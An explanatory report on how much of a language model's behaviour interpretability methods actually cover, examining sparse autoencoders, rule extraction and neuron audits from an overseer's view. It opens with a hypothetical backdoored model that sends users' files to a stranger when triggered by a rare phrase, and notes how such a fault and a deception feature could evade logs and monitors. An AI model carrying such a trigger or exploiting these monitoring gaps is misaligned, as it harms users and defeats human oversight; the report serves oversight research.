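Experts can't weight a danger that nobody has thought of. A model might behave well unless a request contains one odd phrase, in which case it sends the user's files to a stranger. If ordinary users type the phrase once in a billion requests, a log of a million requests has a 99.9 per cent chance of not containing it. An analyst who then correctly explains the model's response to every request in the log achieves 100 per cent coverage and precision.

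Now imagine a second model that is the same except that it lacks the fault. Given the same requests, it would produce the same log, and the analyst would report the same two figures. The figures therefore can't tell an overseer which of the two models is under review. Suppose the overseer initially thought there was a 10 per cent chance of such a fault. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance after a log without the phrase:

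(0.1 × 0.999) / (0.1 × 0.999 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.0999

The chance has fallen from 10 per cent to 9.99 per cent. The fault can still do harm even though the phrase is rare, because an attacker who knows the phrase can type it at any time.

Other kinds of coverage do little better. The analyst compiled the list of behaviours from the log, so sending files to a stranger isn't on it, and nobody can trace the causes of a harmful answer the model hasn't yet given. Coverage of internal computation is more promising, because the weights that respond to the phrase are in the model whether or not anyone types it. But researchers often measure this coverage on ordinary text too. One of Barez and colleagues' measures, unexplained variance, is an average over a chosen set of prompts, so a mechanism that stays inactive on all of them adds nothing to it.

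The same gap appears in Mullins's formal definition of an explainable classifier, which allows some "edge cases" to have no explanation if their total size is zero. Mullins mainly means inputs exactly on the boundary between two predictions. But where inputs vary continuously, a single input that triggers a fault also has a size of zero, so a classifier could meet the definition even if the fault is unexplained.

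### Whether anyone can count internal computation

Barez and colleagues give an example in which researchers had examined 30 per cent of a model's computations, but they add the caveat "assume we can quantify this measure". Researchers have no agreed unit for calculating such a percentage. They could count neurons, connections or features, and each would give a different total.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for a set of features that could serve as the standard units. Such a set would have to be unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They compared sparse autoencoders of different sizes, including eight with 768 to 98,304 features, trained on the small language model GPT-2. Adding some features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one improved the smaller one's reconstruction of the model's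 activity, so the smaller one had been incomplete. But the features of larger autoencoders were often combinations. One that stood for Einstein broke down into features including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

Leask and colleagues illustrate the problem with coloured shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each of three colours and three shapes, while a larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". An analyst who understands the colours but not the shapes has explained half of the smaller autoencoder's features and fully explained none of the larger one's. Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of autoencoder size is subjective, although they think the features can still be useful.

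Some measures avoid counting units. Loss recovery, which Barez and colleagues describe, tests how well a model still works after researchers replace its real activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction. The loss is a measure of the model's prediction errors:

loss recovery = (loss without the activations − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss without the activations − normal loss)

Suppose a model's normal loss is 2, and it rises to 2.6 when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activations. If researchers remove the activations by setting them to zero and the loss rises to 8, loss recovery is (8 − 2.6) / (8 − 2), or 90 per cent. If they set the activations to their average values instead and the loss rises only to 4, loss recovery is (4 − 2.6) / (4 − 2), or 70 per cent. Researchers use both methods. An autoencoder can also reproduce the activations by a different method from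 the model's own, so even a perfect score would not show how the model computes them.

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, draw a model as a graph in which each node is an operation and check what share of the nodes has a verified explanation. They also require an explanation of how the parts combine. An analyst might know how a medical model scores a patient's age and blood pressure but not whether it adds or multiplies the two scores. Merry and colleagues applied their test to a model of heart disease risk that doctors use in New Zealand. For a large language model, someone would still have to choose how finely to divide the graph, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts; a thousand parts form 499,500 pairs.

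The lack of agreed units matters less for comparisons. If two autoencoders reconstruct the same activations on the same text, and one leaves 20 per cent of the variance unexplained and the other 35 per cent, the first is more complete by that measure, whatever the true units are. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) provides some support from a related problem, in which AI systems answer questions about medical images and can decline those they are unsure of. The researchers calculated what share of the questions each method could answer while keeping errors below a limit, then recalculated it with weights of up to nine for the most consequential questions. The weights roughly halved the share on one set of questions and raised it slightly on another, but the ranking of the methods hardly changed on either.

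A ranking is enough for a researcher choosing between two autoencoders, but an overseer also has to know whether the better one is good enough, which a ranking can't show. The autoencoder that leaves 35 per cent unexplained might even be more useful, if it is the only one with a feature for the mechanism behind the 40 harmful answers.

### Other meanings of the word

In statistics, coverage probability is how often the ranges a method produces, such as 95 per cent confidence intervals, contain the true value. It measures how often the method is right, so it is closer to what this report calls precision.

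In software engineering, code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that tests have run. High code coverage reveals little about a language model, because the model runs largely the same code for every request and the differences in its behaviour come from the weights.

Researchers who study systems that may decline to answer use "coverage" in yet another way. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), it is the share of cases that a system decides itself rather than passing to a human reviewer. A system can have 100 per cent coverage in this sense even if nobody can explain any of its decisions.

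## Rules extracted from trained models and their measured coverage

The log in the medicine example was fixed, so the analyst could only study requests that users had already sent. Someone with access to the model can also test it on new inputs. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) used this approach to extract rules from trained models and measured what share of cases each rule covered.

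### How Anchors builds a rule

Anchors explains one prediction at a time. Suppose a model has classed the review "This movie is not bad" as positive. Anchors looks for a few words that are enough to keep the prediction positive, whatever else the review contains. It finds the rule "if a review contains 'not' and 'bad', the model predicts positive". Ribeiro and colleagues call such a rule an anchor.

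To test a possible rule, the program keeps the words in the rule and replaces others with random words of the same part of speech, favouring similar ones. For tables of data, such as loan applications, it keeps the values named in the rule and takes the rest from another row. The rule's precision is the share of these altered inputs for which the model's prediction stays the same. Its coverage is how often an input meets the rule's conditions when the program alters inputs without fixing anything. The program then tries to

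maximise coverage(A), subject to P(precision(A) ≥ *τ*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

Here A is the rule, *τ* is the minimum precision, and *δ* is the accepted risk of misjudging the precision. The researchers set *τ* at 95 per cent and *δ* at 5 per cent. The program looks for the rule that covers the most cases while being very likely to meet the minimum precision.

There are far too many possible rules to try them all, so the program builds them up gradually:

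1. Start with a rule that has no conditions and so applies to every input.
2. Make longer rules by adding one condition at a time, taken from the input to be explained.
3. Estimate the precision of each rule by sampling altered inputs, and keep the ten most precise rules.
4. If any of them is almost certainly at least 95 per cent precise, save it, unless an earlier saved rule is wider.
5. Return to step 2, ignoring any new rule that is no wider than the saved one, and stop when no rules remain.

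Each sample requires a query to the model. To save queries, the program takes new samples only for the leading rule and the rival most likely to overtake it, and stops when it can distinguish them well enough. A rule with a true precision of 95 per cent has a 4.8 per cent chance (0.95⁵⁹) of being right 59 times in a row. An analyst who sees 59 successes and no failures can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the rule's precision is at least 95 per cent.

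The search always ends, because a rule that lists every detail of the input is always precise enough. Ribeiro and colleagues show a case close to this extreme. A model gave a man a 57 per cent chance of earning more than $50,000, and almost any change to his details reversed the prediction. The anchor for this prediction has nine conditions, including his age, race, occupation and marital status. The researchers expect such narrow rules for borderline predictions and for very rare outcomes. Harmful answers are usually rare, so an overseer should expect this method to give its narrowest rules for them.

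The downloadable version of Anchors for text differs from the published method. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) explain in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* that by default it chooses the shortest rule instead of measuring coverage, because measuring coverage can be slow or require a collection of texts that the user lacks. Shorter rules tend to apply to more texts, but a rule with one rare word, such as "scrumptious", may apply to fewer restaurant reviews than a rule with two common words. The software also replaces words with a placeholder instead of similar words, so it measures precision on sentences that nobody would write.

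Lopardo and colleagues found the method sound on simple models that add up a weight for each word, where it chooses the words that push the prediction most strongly towards the result. Their analysis held up when a language model supplied more natural replacements. In one of their examples, the rule that a review with the words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine" is positive has a precision of 97 per cent and a coverage of 12 per cent.

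### What one rule covers, and what ten cover

Ribeiro and colleagues tested Anchors with simulated users, on data about salaries, re-arrest after prison and loan repayment. They trained three models on each data set: a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs; a set of 400 boosted decision trees, whose outputs are added together; and a small neural network. Each simulated user saw the anchor rule for one prediction, applied it to new cases, and made no prediction where it did not apply.

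Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME, their earlier method, which gives each detail of an input a weight for how strongly it pushed the prediction either way. These weights are meant to hold for similar inputs, but a LIME explanation doesn't show how similar an input has to be, a problem they call unclear coverage. In the review "This movie is not bad", for example, the word "not" gets a positive weight. A reader might conclude that "not" also counts in favour of a film in "This movie is not very good", where it does the opposite. An anchor avoids this problem because its conditions show exactly where it applies.

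| Data and model | Anchor precision | Anchor coverage | LIME precision if applied to every case | LIME coverage at the anchors' precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries, logistic regression | 95.6% | 10.7% | 81.0% | 21.6% |
| Salaries, boosted trees | 96.2% | 9.7% | 81.0% | 20.2% |
| Salaries, neural network | 95.6% | 7.6% | 79.6% | 17.3% |
| Re-arrest, logistic regression | 95.8% | 6.8% | 76.6% | 17.3% |
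| Re-arrest, boosted trees | 94.8% | 4.8% | 71.7% | 2.6% |
| Re-arrest, neural network | 93.4% | 1.1% | 65.7% | 1.5% |
| Loans, logistic regression | 99.7% | 28.6% | 80.2% | 12.2% |
| Loans, boosted trees | 99.3% | 28.4% | 79.9% | 9.1% |
| Loans, neural network | 96.7% | 16.6% | 77.0% | 5.4% |

The anchors' precision is close to 95 per cent or higher in every row because the method requires it. This is an achievement, since the researchers balanced the data so that a guess would be right only about half the time. The method sets no minimum for coverage, which ranges from 28.6 per cent down to 1.1 per cent, or about one case in ninety.

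The LIME figures show how much accuracy can fall when users don't know which cases an explanation covers. For the boosted trees on the re-arrest data, the same explanations were right 94.8 per cent of the time on the 2.6 per cent of cases where they worked best, but 71.7 per cent of the time when the simulated user applied them to everyone. Finding those best cases required looking at the answers in the test data, which a real user can't do. Neither method had wider coverage overall. The advantage of anchors is that readers can tell when to stop using them, and students in a small study mostly did.

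A set of anchors can cover much more than a single one. Ribeiro and colleagues select sets greedily, first picking the rule that covers the most cases, then repeatedly adding the rule that covers the most of what is left. Each further rule adds less, as with a covering algorithm. For the boosted trees on the re-arrest data, coverage rose from an average of 4.8 per cent for one rule to about 50 per cent for ten selected rules. Ten average rules would reach 48 per cent only if none of them overlapped, so the selected rules must have been unusually wide or overlapped very little.

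### Precise rules that predict very little

An analyst can also make a rule more precise by making its prediction vaguer. A forecast that tomorrow's temperature will be between −40 and 50 degrees is nearly always right, but the range is too wide to help anyone decide what to wear. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) introduced a way to measure this vagueness.

Analysts often draw general conclusions about a model from explanations of a few predictions. In the paper's main example, a language model judges whether film reviews are positive, and a method called SHAP gives each word a score between −1 and 1 for how much it pushed the judgement towards positive. In one review, "memorable" scored 0.48, while "for" scored almost zero. From these scores, an analyst could easily conclude that the model always gives great weight to strongly positive words and ignores words like "for".

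Zhou and colleagues turned the first half of this conclusion into a rule that they could test: words more positive than "memorable" have a score between 0.48 and 1. They then measured its coverage, as a share of all words, and its precision, which they call validity. They also introduced a third measure:

sharpness = 1 − chance that a random word's score falls in the predicted range

The rule had a coverage of 1.6 per cent, a validity of 3.1 per cent and a sharpness of 99.8 per cent, so its prediction was narrow but nearly always wrong. The analyst had still noticed a real pattern, because only 0.2 per cent of all words score that high, and such scores are about 15 times as common among very positive words. To reach a validity of 90 per cent, the researchers had to widen the predicted range to between −0.01 and 1. Sharpness then fell to 28.6 per cent, so about 71 per cent of all words would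 fit the prediction.

The second half of the conclusion was little more accurate. Scores for stop words, common words such as "the" and "of", fell between −0.05 and 0.05 only 64 per cent of the time.

Looking at more explanations helps, but only somewhat. Zhou and colleagues simulated analysts who saw 1, 10 or 30 reviews with explanations. One group began with an expectation about how the model treats a type of word and adjusted it to what they saw. A second group relied only on the range of scores they had seen, and a third made a separate rule for each word. The table gives the average validity over five random selections of reviews, with sharpness in brackets.

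| How the analyst generalises | 1 review | 10 reviews | 30 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive words, from an expectation | 63% (57%) | 71% (52%) | 66% (56%) |
| Stop words, from an expectation | 58% (53%) | 56% (56%) | 57% (55%) |
| Positive words, from observed scores | 45% (56%) | 75% (32%) | 82% (26%) |
| Stop words, from observed scores | 73% (33%) | 84% (25%) | 86% (24%) |
| Each word separately | 41% (68%) | 68% (48%) | 78% (39%) |

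Analysts who began with an expectation about stop words were no better after 30 reviews than after one. Those who relied on observed scores improved, mostly by making vaguer predictions. Their rule for stop words was right 86 per cent of the time after 30 reviews, but a random word would have satisfied it 76 per cent of the time. Writing a separate rule for each word produced more than 500 rules, but they covered only about half of the words in new reviews. When the researchers chose reviews to include as many different words as possible, these rules covered more words but were right less often, because common words appeared too rarely in those reviews.

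Zhou and colleagues then spent about three hours writing a better set of nine rules by hand, using 300 reviews. They aimed for 90 per cent validity and tested the rules on 1,910 other reviews. The set covered 100 per cent of words with a validity of 89.4 per cent. But its sharpness was only 26.2 per cent, so random words would have fitted the predictions about 74 per cent of the time. Only three rules had a sharpness above 50 per cent. All three were about negation or strongly negative words, and together they covered less than 6 per cent of the text. The researchers call the result "only a crude understanding".

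A second test, on a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing, gave similar results. Eleven rules reached 100 per cent coverage, 90 per cent validity and 29 per cent sharpness. So an overseer who receives rules with high precision and coverage should also ask how often a random guess would satisfy them. Even a sharp set of rules would describe only the scores that SHAP gives to words, and SHAP may misrepresent how the model works.

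### Rules for features inside a language model

A model that writes text has far more possible outputs than one that sorts reviews, so researchers have tried to find rules for smaller parts of it. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) did this for attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model. At each word, an attention head brings in information from the text so far, giving each word in it a share of attention. The shares add up to 1. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each head's output to separate it into features, then looked for rules that predict when each feature is active.

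The extracted rules come in three types. A skip-gram rule applies when one item follows another, with any text in between. For example, the name of a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely to be the next word. An absence rule describes an exception, so "English" becomes less likely if the city is Montreal. A counting rule depends on how often something has appeared. For example, one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small tends to become more active when the word "games" appears several times.

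Exceptions arise because an attention head has a limited amount of attention to divide among words. One feature is active at the "com" in a web address, provided the head attends to the "://" before it. If the address contains "twitter", that word draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading texts that strongly activate it. In this case they would see many web addresses and conclude that the feature stands for web addresses. They wouldn't see the exception, because the texts that reveal it don't activate the feature.

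Friedman and colleagues report such exceptions for over a quarter of features in the first layer and a majority of features overall. Between 5 and 25 per cent of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained something that could suppress the feature. When the researchers added a suppressing word to the start of a text, the feature became less active, and each further copy reduced its activity more.

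For each feature, about 600 million pairs of items could form a skip-gram rule. The researchers used the model's weights to narrow these to 10,000 and then ranked them. They report that around 100 skip-gram rules are enough to describe most features well. F1, a score that is high only if precision and recall are both high, was generally lower in later layers, where the rules also had to be longer.

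Some sets of rules never predicted that the feature would be active. Their precision is zero divided by zero, which the researchers recorded as 1, or 100 per cent. If the rules for five features never predict activity and the rules for another five have a precision of 70 per cent, average precision is 85 per cent, even though half of the features have no working explanation. Recall and F1 are both zero for those features, so an overseer can spot the problem by asking for either figure.

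The choice of test texts can also raise precision. For each feature, half of the examples were those that activated it most strongly, and half were random examples that did not activate it. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that such a test will rarely include a near miss, such as a Twitter address. The feature is also far more common in the test than in ordinary text. Suppose a feature is active at one word in 1,000, and its rules correctly flag 90 per cent of those words but also flag 2 per cent of all other words. In a test with equal numbers of active and inactive words, precision is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.02), or 98 per cent. In ordinary text it is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.01998), or 4 per cent.

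### Rules for the parts that arithmetic depends on

A rule for when a feature is active does not show whether the model needs that feature. In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) present MechaRule, a program that first finds parts of a model that affect its answers and then looks for rules that predict when those parts have an effect. They tested it on arithmetic problems with whole numbers up to 299, using three language models with between 1.5 and 7 billion weights.

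MechaRule tests units, which are single numbers in the output of a model's layers. It switches a unit off by setting it to its average value. Testing tens of thousands of units one at a time would take too long, so MechaRule switches them off in groups. If few answers change, it discards the group. Otherwise it splits the group in half and tests each half, until it finds single units that change about a fifth or more of the answers in some set of problems when switched off.

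For each unit, the program then looks for a rule that predicts which answers will change. The rule's conditions are facts about the problem, such as whether the first number is divisible by 3 or the result lies between 175 and 200. The researchers counted a rule as good if its predictions on new problems had a correlation of at least 0.7 (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance) with the actual changes.

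| Model | Problems solved normally | Units found | Units with a good rule | Correct answers that at least one unit can spoil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 | 100% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 | 100% |
| GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 | 100% |

For every problem that a model solved, the researchers could make the answer wrong by switching off just one of these units. Yet only 241 of the 485 units, about half, had a good rule. With a second task included, Sovrano and colleagues report good rules for 399 of 1,749 units, or 23 per cent. Finding units that matter is evidently much easier than describing when they matter. The counts also depend on the scoring method. When the researchers selected and scored the rules on all the problems together, the numbers of good rules in the table changed to 41, 10 and 224.

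An overseer could easily read too much into the figure of 100 per cent. GPT-J's correct answers make up only 2 per cent of the test. The figure is also easier to reach than it seems, since 40 units that each spoiled a random fifth of the correct answers would together spoil 99.99 per cent of them. A model can fail for many reasons when a unit is removed, so the failure does not show how the model calculates. Sovrano and colleagues claim only that the units are necessary under this kind of test. Even a good rule may explain little, because it is only required to apply to 0.5 per cent of the relevant problems.

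The fast search also misses some units. For part of the experiment, the researchers tested every candidate unit individually and found 596 that could spoil correct answers. MechaRule had found 456 of them with 2 to 4 per cent of the tests. It found all 89 of the units with the strongest effects, and 131 of the 140 it missed were in the weakest group.

### When a few rules cover most cases

In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) used an earlier version of Anchors and found that two rules covered 65 per cent of cases in salary data and 81 per cent in hospital readmission data, with high precision. One of their anchors predicts a salary of $50,000 or less for anyone with no education beyond high school. The models were complex, but their predictions for most people followed simple rules. When a model behaves like this, a short explanation can cover many cases without becoming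 vague.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* reports that, for most of the behaviours, ten or fewer explanations covered every image the researchers kept. This seems even more encouraging, but the researchers counted an image as covered if any one of its valid explanations was among those few. That is a much easier test than finding everything the model relied on, because a single image often has dozens or hundreds of valid explanations, and in one case the average was over 10,000. A few explanations were widely shared, while many others each applied to only a few images.

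An explanation could have wide coverage and still make little sense. One of the most widely shared explanations for how a model recognised ships combined the concepts "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage". This might help an overseer notice that the model relies on irrelevant details, but the method may instead have matched the model's internal activity to the wrong word.

*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) reports high coverage for a model that sorts scientific papers by topic. The model uses the words in a paper and in papers up to two citation links away. For each paper, Cavalcante and Rocha found a minimal set of word occurrences that guarantees the model's prediction, whichever other words are removed. They then trained a decision tree to predict the model's topic from these sets and treated each path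 through the tree as a rule. They compared the result with LogicXGNN, another recent method for extracting rules. Fidelity in the table is the share of test papers for which the full set of rules gives the same topic as the model.

| Collection of papers | Rules | Fidelity | Covered by the ten widest rules | LogicXGNN: rules | LogicXGNN: fidelity | LogicXGNN: covered by the ten widest rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
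| Cora | 77 | 90.7% | 79.8% | 318 | 78.6% | 34.6% |
| Citeseer | 72 | 83.5% | 85.5% | 445 | 76.6% | 20.4% |
| PubMed | 31 | 99.9% | 98.8% | 153 | 69.7% | 53.4% |

Both methods explained the same model with trees of the same maximum depth, so these results show that the choice of method can matter as much as the model. However, this model is easy to explain because it adds up a fixed weight for each word and picks the topic with the highest total. The researchers could therefore calculate exactly which words guarantee a prediction, which nobody can do for a large language model.

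The rules also use information about the answer they are supposed to predict, which probably raises their fidelity. Their conditions refer to the words that guarantee the model's prediction, and the researchers can identify those words only after they know the prediction. An overseer would not have this information for a paper that the model has not yet sorted, so they could not apply the rules without running the model first.

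The rules also have a long tail. In the Cora collection, the ten widest rules cover 2,162 of the 2,708 papers, and the other 67 cover the remaining 546, or about eight each. In Citeseer, the average outside the top ten is also about eight. Cavalcante and Rocha do not report the fidelity of individual rules, so a reader can't tell whether disagreements with the model are concentrated in these small rules, as errors were in most of the data sets Weiss studied.

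## How much of a language model current explanations cover

An explanation of a model cannot cover activity that is missing from the components it starts with. Friedman and colleagues extracted rules from GPT-2 small that predict when a feature is active, and those features came from a sparse autoencoder. If the autoencoder failed to turn some of the model's activity into features, the rules cannot cover it.

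Researchers have published coverage figures for features, circuits and models' written reasoning. These figures are shares of different things, so an overseer can't use them to rank the methods. For features, the usual figure is a share of the variation in a model's activations. For circuits, it is a share of a task score or of the prompts that researchers tried. For written reasoning, it is often a share of the influences that researchers planted.

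### What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

Researchers usually report a sparse autoencoder's error, the activity that its features can't rebuild, as a share of the variance, which measures how much the activations vary around their average:

fraction unexplained = average squared error / variance of the activations

The result is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for an autoencoder that does no better than always giving the average. By this measure, some autoencoders look nearly perfect. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained autoencoders on Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights. These autoencoders explained 99.96 per cent of the variance.

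That figure hides a large gap. In many language models, a few of the numbers in the activations are far larger than the rest, at least on some words. Because of them, most of the variance lies along a single direction. In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, this direction accounts for between 70 and 99.9 per cent of it. An autoencoder that rebuilds this one direction well gets a high score even if it does badly on everything else, as the formula shows:

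fraction unexplained = *w* × *u*_dominant + (1 − *w*) × *u*_rest

Here *w* is the dominant direction's share of the variance, and the two *u* terms are the fractions unexplained along that direction and outside it. For Qwen-2.5-7B, *w* is about 99.89 per cent, *u*_dominant is almost zero and *u*_rest is 33 per cent. The total unexplained fraction is therefore 0.11 per cent of 33 per cent, or about 0.04 per cent. The very large values often depend little on what the text says, so an overseer should care much more about the 33 per cent.

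Delisle and Tan's standard autoencoders left 12 to 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained across the models they tested. Removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards cut the unexplained share by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, to roughly 22 per cent, but by less than 5 per cent in the other models. Their autoencoders were fairly small, so larger ones may do better. In Gemma Scope 2, a collection of autoencoders released by other researchers, the error outside the dominant direction is about twice the reported total. Other collections avoid much of this distortion by rescaling the activations.

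The features can also change from one training run to the next. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened without them, then trained new autoencoders from different random starting points. In the five worst-affected models, 47 to 63 per cent of all features reappeared in another run, but only 5 to 11 per cent of the 50 most important ones did. An overseer who studied those 50 would have found few of them in a second run. After the correction, at least 73 per cent of the top 50 reappeared in the affected models.

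Training a larger autoencoder may not remove the error. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined what autoencoders failed to rebuild in three open models. About half of the error was a simple linear function of the activations, and it probably included features that the autoencoder had not learned yet. The other half was harder to account for, and in the middle layers its share of the variance stayed about the same as the autoencoders grew, if they used the same number of features at a time. Larger autoencoders also did poorly on mostly the same passages as smaller ones. The harder half of the error worsened the model's predictions in proportion to its size.

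### Concepts without a feature

An autoencoder with a low error can still lack features for some concepts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's main models. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them.

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a real language model, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers that combined about 20 of those features. In the more realistic version of the test, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others. All four autoencoder designs trained on this data explained about 71 per cent of the variance,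 but three found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, found 43 per cent. Nearly all the features they found were common ones.

An autoencoder can explain so much variance with so few features partly because a few common features account for most of the activity. At the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all feature activity. About a third of the features are active in fewer than one sample in 10,000 and together make up less than 0.2 per cent of the activity, so an autoencoder could miss all of them with almost no effect on its score. Autoencoders can also miss features that aren't rare. When all the features were equally common, a design called BatchTopK found only three of the 3,200 while still explaining 67 per cent of the variance, although TopK found 99.9 per cent of the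 features.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real models, but fixed some of the autoencoders' parts at random values or let those parts change only slightly from a random start. If the usual tests can tell whether an autoencoder has learned a model's own concepts, these restricted autoencoders should score much worse than fully trained ones.

| Test | Fully trained | With random parts |
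|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well people or models can interpret the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well single features match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The differences are small. Trained features may still be better in ways that the tests miss, but a developer can't use such scores to prove that the features are the model's own. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) also reports that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which standard software found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.

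### Features that miss cases

A feature can miss many of the cases it seems to represent. When researchers label a feature by looking only at texts that activate it, as with the one for web addresses, they can judge its precision well but not its recall.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) measured recall on a simple concept, the first letter of a word. One feature in the small open model Gemma-2-2B seemed to stand for words that start with S. It was active on most of these words but not on "short", even though the model could spell "short". A feature for the word "short" itself was active instead and carried the first-letter information. When the researchers removed that information from the second feature, switching the feature off no longer had much effect on the model's spelling. They call this feature absorption because the narrow feature has absorbed part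 of the broad one.

Absorption happens because training rewards an autoencoder for using few features at a time. Representing "short" takes two active features if one stands for the word and another for its first letter. If the "short" feature also includes the first letter, the autoencoder can make an equally good copy with one. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption improves an autoencoder's training score in a simple case where the narrow concept never occurs without the broad one, as "short" never occurs without an initial S. They also found absorption in all of the several hundred autoencoders they tested on real language models. Autoencoders that used few features at a time tended to produce first-letter features with high precision and low recall, while those that used many tended to do the opposite.

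*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which a concept occurs ten times and its main feature catches seven of them, a recall of 70 per cent. Other features catch the remaining three, so the autoencoder as a whole captures all ten. But if the concept were deception and an overseer used the main feature as an alarm, the overseer would miss three cases in ten, even if every alarm were correct.

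Newer training methods reduce the problem. On Gemma-2-2B, a penalty introduced in *C²R* (2026) cuts the absorption score from 0.199 to 0.059, which means that other features take over about 6 per cent of a concept's cases instead of 20 per cent. This hardly changes reconstruction quality. A stronger penalty lowers the score to 0.043 but makes reconstruction slightly worse. Absorption was no worse for rare letters than for common ones, which is encouraging, but even a rare letter is far more common than most dangerous behaviour.

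It is easy to check which letter a word starts with, but for most features nobody has a list of the texts that should activate them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, got around this by showing a language model 15 texts that activate a feature and asking it to write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. This is a form of recall, measured on texts similar to those already known to activate the feature.

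Of 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for interpretability, all but 82 were active on more than half of the new texts. Of those 82, 23 were active on a fifth or fewer. Differences between the new texts and the originals do not explain these failures. Human judges compared the originals with a sample of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature, and rated 79 per cent of the sample "indistinguishable", compared with 83 per cent for genuine activating texts.

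These results cover only a minority of features. Tian and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 features from an autoencoder with a million and discarded 79 per cent of them. They excluded features that were active fewer than 15 times in 2 million words and word fragments, and features that often became inactive when the surrounding text was shortened. The sensitivity of rare features, which could include those for rare and dangerous behaviour, is therefore unknown. Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders got larger, so a developer who adds features to reduce reconstruction error may end up with features that miss more cases on average.

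### Copying activations without the computation

Even an autoencoder with no error and a sensitive feature for every concept would not show an overseer how the model reaches its answers, because it starts from activations that the model has already computed. Suppose a model is asked for the sum of 7 and 5, and the activations in one layer represent 12. A feature for "the total is 12" could rebuild those activations perfectly, but it would not show whether the model added the numbers or had memorized the sum from its training data. The two methods would give different results on sums that the model has never seen. The feature also would not show whether any later layer uses the 12.

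An autoencoder can also add structure that the model does not have. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, dozens of features together rebuilt the dominant direction. Each feature also pointed partly in other directions, and these extra parts cancelled out when the features were active together. Switching off one feature disrupted the cancellation and made the model's predictions worse. In four models, removing only a feature's extra part did 88 to 100 per cent as much damage as removing the whole feature. A researcher who saw the damage would naturally conclude that the model relied on that feature, but much of the damage probably came from the way the autoencoder had divided up the signal.

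The method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use to describe activations in words has the same limit, since it too rewards an accurate copy of the activations. The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they studied, and can mention details such as a user's occupation when the model could infer them from the conversation. They help an overseer find out what information a model has at a given moment, but they don't explain how the model got that information or what it will do with it.

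### Neurons instead of features

Studying the model's own neurons avoids the copying error because it doesn't involve a second network. Researchers had mostly given up on this approach by 2023. An Anthropic study that year scored how well people could interpret a small model's neurons on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. An OpenAI project found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

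Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has since taken the opposite view. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative activations of one neuron. About 7 per cent of poles have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the other 2 to 4 per cent. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts turn out to have started with one and expanded from it. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

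Cammarata calls these audits preliminary and warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single function. If the results hold up, they improve coverage in two ways. A percentage of neurons has a clear meaning, unlike a percentage of features, because a model has a fixed number of neurons. A neuron with one main function may also need only a short description.

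But 90 per cent is a share of neuron poles, so an overseer can't read it as a share of the model's behaviour or computation. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million of these neurons, each with two poles, so 2 per cent of the poles is still some 65,000. The estimate also leaves out the attention heads, which move information between words. Anyone who understood every neuron separately would still have to work out how they combine.

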